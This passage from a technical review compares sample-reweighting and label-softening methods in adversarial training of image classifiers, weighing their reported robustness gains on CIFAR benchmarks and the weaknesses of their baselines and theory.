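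With TRADES, the weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.71 points on ResNet-18 and 1.46 on the wide network, but some of the gain may come from a stronger consistency term rather than from favouring vulnerable images. TRADES multiplies this term by a coefficient, which was 4 for the ResNet-18 baseline and 6 for the wide one. The weighted version used a coefficient of 5 and, from epoch 76, multiplied it by a weight of at least 1.6, which gave every image a coefficient of at least 8. ResNet-18's standard accuracy fell from 83.56% to 82.03%, as one would expect from a stronger term. Unweighted TRADES with a coefficient of 8 or more would have been a fairer baseline.

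A similar problem affects the weights in plain adversarial training. The published algorithm doesn't scale them to average one, and most images have weights far below one. The whole update therefore shrinks when the weights take effect, much as it would if the learning rate were cut again.

### Learning the weights from held-out images

The formulas so far all fix in advance which images get more weight. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Holtz, Weng and Mishne, 2022) introduces BiLAW, a method that learns the weighting during training. A small second network sets each image's weight from a list of margins, one for each class. A class's margin is the probability of the true class minus the probability of that class. Holtz and colleagues use the full list because an attacked image often ends up in a class other than the closest rival, so a single margin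 leaves out useful information.

The method is a bilevel optimisation, which means that it solves one training problem inside another. Each update works as follows:

1. Make a trial update of the classifier using the current weights.
2. Attack a batch of held-out images and measure the trial classifier's loss on them.
3. Adjust the small network so that its weights would have made this loss lower.
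4. Discard the trial update, recompute the weights and update the real classifier.

The signal in step 3 depends on the dot product of two gradients, one from the training image and one averaged over the held-out images:

$$s_i=\nabla_\theta\ell_i\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{held-out}}$$

If $s_i$ is positive, training on image $i$ also lowers the held-out loss, so the method raises its weight.

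This procedure learns to give hard images more weight, although nothing in its design requires it to. Birds, cats and other animals got large weights more often than ships and cars, and some highly weighted images are difficult even for people to recognise. This seems like good evidence for favouring hard images, since the weights come from performance on images outside the training set.

However, the procedure favours hard images. A dot product grows with the length of both gradients, and hard images tend to have longer ones. If the gradients of a hard image and an easy image align equally well with the held-out gradient, the hard image gets the stronger signal. Hard images also contribute most of the held-out loss. The method accounts for the effect of only one update, so it could miss harm that builds up over many epochs.

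Holtz and colleagues also tried setting each weight in proportion to $s_i$, without the small network. On the wide network this gave 42.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below the 48.0% for plain adversarial training. The raw signal is evidently a poor guide to robustness, and it isn't clear why the small network makes it so much more useful.

BiLAW reached 51.4%, 3.4 points above plain adversarial training, and combining it with TRADES raised accuracy from 52.1% to 53.6%. These figures come from only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points at accuracies near 50%, so the 1.5-point gain with TRADES could easily be chance.

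The plain baseline also looks weak. Fakorede and colleagues got 51.90% and Jianfu Zhang and colleagues got 52.51% from plain adversarial training on a slightly deeper network, both above BiLAW's 51.4%. Differences in training and in the test images make this comparison rough. But BiLAW used held-out images to decide when to stop training, and a baseline that missed its best stopping point would look worse for that reason alone.

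The results for standard accuracy are more impressive. Adding BiLAW to TRADES raised standard accuracy from 83.1% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.5% to 62.8% on CIFAR-100, without reducing accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES usually loses considerable robustness for gains of that size. On CIFAR-100, cutting its coefficient from 6 to 1 raised standard accuracy to 62.4% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.9% to 22.2%.

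### AutoAttack results side by side

The table gives each scheme's CIFAR-10 result on a wide network with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, next to the unweighted result from the same paper. For Liu and colleagues, the unweighted result comes from the leaderboard instead.

| Scheme | Favours | Base method | Without weights (%) | With weights (%) | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
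| True-class probability | Middling images | Fast adversarial training | 44.48 | 46.15 | +1.67 | Liu and colleagues |
| MeoW | Typical images | Plain | 52.51 | 53.92 | +1.41 | Jianfu Zhang and colleagues |
| MeoW | Typical images | TRADES | 53.00 | 55.60 | +2.60 | Jianfu Zhang and colleagues |
| GAIRAT | Vulnerable images | Plain | 52.51 | 41.39 | −11.12 | Jianfu Zhang and colleagues |
| GAIRAT | Vulnerable images | TRADES | 53.00 | 48.71 | −4.29 | Jianfu Zhang and colleagues |
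| MAIL | Vulnerable images | Plain | 52.51 | 47.29 | −5.22 | Jianfu Zhang and colleagues |
| MAIL | Vulnerable images | TRADES | 53.00 | 52.81 | −0.19 | Jianfu Zhang and colleagues |
| Vulnerability-aware weights | Vulnerable images | Plain | 51.90 | 51.94 | +0.04 | Fakorede and colleagues |
| Vulnerability-aware weights | Vulnerable images | TRADES | 53.09 | 54.55 | +1.46 | Fakorede and colleagues |
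| BiLAW (1,000 test images) | Vulnerable images, as learned | Plain | 48.0 | 51.4 | +3.4 | Holtz and colleagues |
| BiLAW (1,000 test images) | Vulnerable images, as learned | TRADES | 52.1 | 53.6 | +1.5 | Holtz and colleagues |

Only Jianfu Zhang and colleagues compared the two sides directly. MeoW beat GAIRAT by 12.5 points and MAIL by 6.6 with plain adversarial training, and by 6.9 and 2.8 with TRADES. The figures for GAIRAT and MAIL seem reliable, since Fakorede and colleagues got similar ones with plain adversarial training (42.29% and 47.10%). But both schemes are weak baselines, because equal weights beat them too.

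None of these papers compares MeoW or Liu and colleagues' weights with vulnerability-aware weights or BiLAW. MeoW's gains are larger than those of the vulnerability-aware weights, with the same type of network and similar baselines. But training lasted 200 epochs with MeoW and 115 with the vulnerability-aware weights, and both comparisons change something besides the weights. The difference is too small to show whether a scheme should favour easy or hard images.

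A clearer pattern appears when one compares the two base methods. Four of the five schemes tested on both did better, relative to equal weights, with TRADES than with plain adversarial training. BiLAW was the exception. With TRADES, the weights multiply the consistency term instead of the cross-entropy on attacked images. This is probably safer because, as with MART, extra weight doesn't push the model harder towards a doubtful label. (MeoW also weights the loss on unaltered images.)

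The formula $p^\beta$ would allow a much cleaner test. A positive $\beta$ gives easier images more weight, and a negative one gives harder images more. Researchers could train the same network with values of $\beta$ from −1 to 1, scaling the weights to average one and changing nothing else. A peak in AutoAttack robustness at a positive value would be good evidence for favouring easier images, while a peak near zero would suggest that equal weights are hard to improve on.

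### How large are the gains?

Other changes to training improve robustness more than weighting examples does. In experiments by Jianfu Zhang and colleagues, adversarial weight perturbation, which alters the model's parameters during training, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.51% to 56.03% while weighting all images equally. Adding MeoW raised it by only another 0.58 points. MeoW added 1.29 points to a method that uses additional training data, but that method had already reached 59.41% on its own.

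More training data makes the largest difference. Fakorede and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with 20 million extra images from a generative model. Plain adversarial training reached 62.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 10 points more than their slightly deeper network reached without the extra images. Vulnerability-aware weights raised this to 62.95%. Adding the weights to TRADES raised accuracy from 63.03% to 64.31%, though the stronger consistency term may again account for part of that gain.

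None of the five papers that propose these weighting schemes tests a language model. An attacker there would change words instead of pixel values, and a measure of hardness would have to cover a whole passage of text rather than one label.

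## Can hard examples be used without overfitting to them?

Adversarial training can use hard examples with less overfitting if it changes how the model learns from them, not only how much weight they get. The best evidence is for softening their labels, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points, more than removing the hard images or giving them less weight. Two other methods put more emphasis on vulnerable images, one through a different loss and one through a consistency term, and both gain roughly a point under AutoAttack, so hard images don't always need less emphasis. There is weaker evidence for using milder attacks on hard images.

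### Softer labels for harder images

A weight changes how fast the model moves towards an image's label, but it leaves the label alone, so a model that trains for long enough can still become fully confident in it. Lee and colleagues change the label instead. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), gives the true class of image $i$ the target probability

$$q_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

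and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Here $s_i$ measures how often the model got the unaltered image wrong, rescaled so that the easiest image scores 0 and the hardest 1. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments $\lambda$ is 0.5. The easiest image keeps a target of 100% for its true class, while the hardest gets 50% for the true class and 5.6% for each of the other nine. Lee and colleagues record the errors up to epoch 90, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, and then switch to the softer labels.

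With a soft label, the pull on the true-class score is $q-p$ instead of $1-p$. For the hardest image it compares with a weight of 0.5 as follows:

| True-class probability after the attack | Ordinary label | Ordinary label, weight 0.5 | Soft label, target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.40 |

The weight halves the gradient at every predicted probability, but the gradient always pushes the true-class probability towards 1. With the soft label, the gradient reaches zero when that probability is 0.5 and reverses above it. At 0.5, the true-class logit is only about 2.2 above the others, and training does not push the margin any wider.

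Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with three alternatives on a wide network, including weights based on the same difficulty scores. They tested robustness with PGD and with the stronger Adaptive Auto Attack:

| Change to plain adversarial training | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | Adaptive Auto Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 56.44 | 51.80 |
| Remove the hardest 10% | 86.44 | 56.18 | 52.56 |
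| Smooth every label equally | 86.96 | 57.20 | 51.99 |
| Weight by difficulty | 86.10 | 57.32 | 53.20 |
| DPLS | 87.13 | 58.43 | 54.03 |

Equal smoothing is a good control because it applied nearly the same total amount of smoothing as DPLS, with an average target of 0.900 against 0.897. Under the stronger attack, DPLS gained 2.23 points and equal smoothing only 0.19, so the gain evidently depends on which images get the soft labels.

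The weights recovered 1.40 of the 2.23 points, so most of the benefit comes from identifying hard images and giving them less weight. Softening the label added the other 0.83 points and avoided the loss of standard accuracy. With TRADES, the pattern was similar but the gains were smaller. Weights raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.88%, and DPLS raised it to 55.19%. The tables give no variation between runs, so the 0.31-point difference between weights and DPLS could be chance. The comparison of training with and without weights changes little else, so it isolates the effect of weighting better than the tests of MeoW and of Liu and colleagues' weights do.

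DPLS also improved robustness on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, where removing hard images hurt slightly, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 83.04% to 84.51%. DPLS keeps hard images in the training set, so this gain makes sense if the model can learn something from them under a weak attack.

On SVHN, DPLS raised accuracy by 23.65 points under PGD but by only 6.81 under Adaptive Auto Attack. The smaller gain is more reliable, because the difference looks like gradient masking, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to reduce the problem by using the soft labels only in the parameter update and not in the attack.

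### How soft should the labels be?

With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the exact softness of the labels had little effect on robust accuracy, which was 54.03% at $\lambda=0.5$, 54.29% at $\lambda=0.3$ and 53.92% at $\lambda=0.1$. With ten classes, a target of 0.1 gives every class the same probability, so the label of the hardest image contains no information. Standard accuracy fell to 85.20% at this setting, but robust accuracy barely changed, which fits the earlier finding that shuffling the labels of hard images reduces robustness only slightly.

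Training doesn't need a long record of errors either. Difficulty scores from the first 10 epochs gave 53.34%, and scores from the first 50 gave 54.05%. Waiting until epoch 100 gave 53.80%, slightly less than at epoch 90.

With plain adversarial training, softening the labels of hard images improved robust accuracy on the hard classes. It rose from 35.98% to 39.44% on birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs, and from 67.62% to 68.66% on the other five classes.

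The theory behind DPLS is less convincing than the experiments. Lee and colleagues extend their model of strong features and memorisation features, and state that the best target for each image is proportional to the strength of its robust feature. But the quantity they optimise is linear in each target, and each target can range from 0.5 to 1, so the optimum is at one end of that range. The model would therefore keep the full label for images whose robust feature is stronger than their memorisation feature, and use 0.5 for the rest. With two classes, a target of 0.5 favours neither class, so this is closer to removing hard images than to a sliding scale. The support for the sliding scale is its better performance in experiments.

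### Labels that follow the model's predictions

The adaptive targets of Liu and colleagues, which beat their weights by five points in fast adversarial training, soften labels without ranking the images in advance. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the target mixes the ordinary label with a moving average of the model's own past predictions:

$$q=b\,\mathbf{1}_y+(1-b)\,\bar p$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the ordinary label, $\bar p$ is the moving average and $b$ sets the mix. If $b=0.5$ and the model has long given an image's true class a probability of 0.2, the target for that class is 0.6. If the learning rate then drops and the model's probability jumps to 0.6 before the average has moved, the loss no longer pushes it higher.

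But the average eventually catches up. Once $\bar p=p$, the gradient with respect to the scores is

$$p-q=b\,(p-\mathbf{1}_y)$$

which is exactly the gradient for an ordinary label with a weight of $b$. By this formula, the target resists a sudden change but sets no lasting limit on confidence. It should therefore act most strongly on images that the model fits quickly late in training, which are the ones most closely linked to robust overfitting.

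Liu and colleagues give no results for standard adversarial training, so Lee and colleagues ran the published code in that setting. The adaptive targets raised accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack from 51.81% to 52.87%. With the weights, the model reached only 25.91% standard accuracy and 21.93% robust accuracy, and adding the adaptive targets raised robust accuracy only to 25.60%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weights don't work in this setting but don't explain why. Weighting by the true-class probability may prevent the model from learning some classes. If it learns two or three classes first and gives the others probabilities near zero, images from those others have almost no influence on later updates. A model that recognised only two or three of the ten classes would have roughly the accuracy that Lee and colleagues saw. The difficulty-based weights in their comparison avoid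 this problem because they start only after 90 epochs.

Two related methods also use a moving average of predictions. Self-adaptive training reached 52.94%, and the method of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues reached 52.84%. Together with the 52.87% for adaptive targets, these results suggest that moving averages add about one point in standard adversarial training. DPLS reached 53.98% in the same tests, but Lee and colleagues ran them all themselves, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the others. The moving-average targets apply to every image, so unlike the DPLS comparison, these results don't isolate the effect of softening hard images' labels.

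### A different loss for small margins

Kanai and colleagues want the model to fit vulnerable images more firmly. Since a larger weight on cross-entropy does little to widen logit margins, they switch to the one-vs-the-rest loss for the images with the smallest margins:

$$\ell_{\text{OVR}}=-z_y+\sum_k\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores, but the one-vs-the-rest loss has a separate term for each score. It pushes the true class's score up from zero and every other score down from zero, even when the true class is already well ahead. In Kanai and colleagues' simplified model of a single image, if the true class has a score of 3 and the other nine each have −3, cross-entropy widens this margin at a rate of 0.024 and the one-vs-the-rest loss at 0.095, about four times as fast.

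In the same model, after a long training time $t$ with weight $w$, the one-vs-the-rest loss produces a margin of about

$$2\log(wt+1)$$

The factor of 2 arises because the true score rises by about $\log t$ while the other scores fall by the same amount. With cross-entropy, the whole margin grows like $\log t$. The ratio between the margins therefore slowly approaches 2, whatever the weights are. With ten classes and equal weights, the margins are 9.1 and 6.8 at $t=100$, a ratio of 1.3, and the ratio reaches only 1.7 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

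Real training came close to this prediction. When Kanai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each loss, the final margin was 1.87 times as large with the one-vs-the-rest loss. On other datasets the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. They also estimated from gradients that the new loss left fewer images with unsafely small margins than plain adversarial training did.

The full method, SOVR, sorts each batch by logit margin. For a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, it applies the new loss to the 40% of images with the smallest margins, multiplied by 0.4, and keeps ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. TSOVR uses the same switch in TRADES, but on unaltered images. These are averages of three runs under AutoAttack:

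| Robust accuracy (%) | Plain | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 variant | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 51.9 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| SVHN | 45.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 |

SOVR beat plain adversarial training in every setting, and Kanai and colleagues found the differences statistically significant. It also beat GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and entropy-weighted training. Its standard accuracy stayed within a percentage point of plain adversarial training's. Adding SOVR to adversarial weight perturbation raised accuracy from 55.0% to 56.0%, so the two methods' benefits don't fully overlap.

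Kanai and colleagues varied the share of each batch that gets the new loss, always adding the most vulnerable images, those with the smallest margins, first. As the share rose, margins on the training images kept growing, but so did the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. AutoAttack accuracy peaked when 40% of the batch got the new loss and was lower when every image did, so limiting the loss to part of the batch does help. Applying it to a random 40% would show whether the choice of images matters or only their number.

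Kanai and colleagues say that SOVR mainly reduces underfitting, and it doesn't solve robust overfitting. They chose their checkpoints by accuracy under PGD on the test images, so the table shows gains at or near peak robust accuracy. The growing gap between training and test accuracy suggests that pushing hard images further could still do damage if training continued.

### More consistency for less robust images

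Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, also emphasise vulnerable images, but without pushing the attacked image directly towards its label. They start from a simple fact about attacks. If an attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, the true class must have a probability of at most one half afterwards. TRADES penalises a changed prediction whatever that probability is. Yang and colleagues derive a bound on robust error that counts changes only when the probability is below one half, and they turn it into the loss

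$$\ell_{\text{LS}}(x,y)+2c\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)\cdot\big(1-p_y(\tilde x)\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the unaltered image with slightly smoothed labels. The second is the consistency term from TRADES, multiplied by a factor that grows as the attack lowers the true-class probability. MART has a similar factor but computes it from the probability before the attack. MART also trains directly on attacked images with their labels. The derivation isn't fully rigorous because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the KL divergence isn't an upper bound on the error it replaces.

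Despite the paper's title, their method, ARoW, regularises every image less than the TRADES model they compare it with, and the reduction is much larger for images that are already robust. They set $c$ to 3, so the coefficient on the consistency term is 4.8 for an image with a true-class probability of 0.2 after the attack, and 0.6 for one at 0.9. The TRADES baseline uses 6 for every image.

A stronger consistency term could explain part of the gain from Fakorede and colleagues' weights, but it can't explain ARoW's gain. On WRN-34-10 with CIFAR-10, ARoW raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.31% to 55.15% and standard accuracy from 85.86% to 87.65%. On CIFAR-100, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 29.07% to 30.42%. Yang and colleagues also varied the coefficients of both methods, and ARoW had the better combination of standard and robust accuracy throughout.

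Label smoothing explains only a little of this. Without it, ARoW still reached 55.01%, while TRADES with smoothing reached 54.66%. But the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the weights, because the gradient in the published update also passes through the factor $1-p_y(\tilde x)$. The model can therefore lower its loss by raising the true-class probability on the attacked image. A test that held the factor constant in the gradient would separate this effect from the weighting. Yang and colleagues also average the model's parameters over training to limit robust overfitting, and report that this helps ARoW considerably.

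They checked which test images benefited by grouping them according to how plain adversarial training had handled them. Under ten-step PGD, ARoW classified 161 more images correctly than TRADES in the three less robust groups and only 5 more in the most robust group. That is what the method should do. But a comparison with MART under AutoAttack gives a different picture of the hardest images:

| True-class probability under plain adversarial training | Images robust with MART | Images robust with ARoW |
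|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 150 | 148 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 729 | 865 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 962 | 984 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,515 | 3,530 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the group just below 0.5, with none in the group below 0.3. ARoW seems to help with images the model almost classifies correctly, but not with the hardest ones.

ARoW also seems to help with difficult classes. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was 31.05% with ARoW and 27.10% with TRADES. On unaltered images, worst-class accuracy was 74.51% with ARoW and 67.10% with TRADES.

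Another experiment complicates the case for favouring vulnerable images. Yang and colleagues tried a factor of $p_y(x)$, which does the opposite of MART's factor by giving more regularisation to images that the model classifies confidently before the attack. It beat MART by a wide margin and was only slightly worse than ARoW. Both this factor and ARoW's strongly regularise images that the model classifies correctly until they are attacked. Only ARoW's also strongly regularises images that the model already gets badly wrong, so the extra regularisation on those images may not be what makes ARoW work.

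SOVR and ARoW are the main evidence that training should not always give hard images less weight. Both emphasise vulnerable images and improve accuracy under AutoAttack. However, SOVR spreads its emphasis over a large share of each batch, and ARoW's gain over MART comes from moderately hard images, so neither result conflicts with the finding that the very hardest images do harm.

### Milder attacks on hard images

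The remaining option is to change the attack. Friendly adversarial training stops PGD at or soon after the first error, which limits how wrong the model can be on the training example. Suppose a full attack would lower the true class's probability to 0.2 in a two-class problem. Stopping just past the boundary leaves it slightly below 0.5, so the gradient on the true-class score has a magnitude of about 0.5 instead of 0.8. If the model never misclassifies an image during the attack, that image still gets all the steps. The method reduces the influence of vulnerable images without changing their labels or weights.

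Yang and colleagues combined early-stopped attacks with TRADES and ARoW on ResNet-18. The ARoW version had higher standard accuracy, at 86.21% against 82.96%, but under AutoAttack the two were close, at 50.07% for ARoW and 49.83% for TRADES. That difference of 0.24 points is about the size of the standard errors. With adversarial weight perturbation in place of early stopping, ARoW's advantage was 1.08 points. Early stopping may reduce the effect of ARoW's factor, because it brings many vulnerable images to similar probabilities. These tests compare TRADES with ARoW, so they don't show how much early stopping contributes by itself.

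Other methods give each image its own perturbation budget. A smaller budget for a hard image shrinks the region that must share its label, so the model may be able to fit the image without changing its output so sharply. Lee and colleagues' training on hard images alone worked better with small budgets. That finding and the *Robust Alignment* result on boundary samples give some reason to expect a benefit from smaller budgets. Larger budgets for robust images, which the model already handles well, would make those images informative again.

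MMA, which sets a separate perturbation budget for each image, had its robust accuracy collapse under AutoAttack in Kanai and colleagues' tests, though its standard accuracy was 2.2 to 7.6 points above that of plain adversarial training. MMA also adapts the loss to each image, so these results can't show how much of the drop in robustness comes from the budgets.
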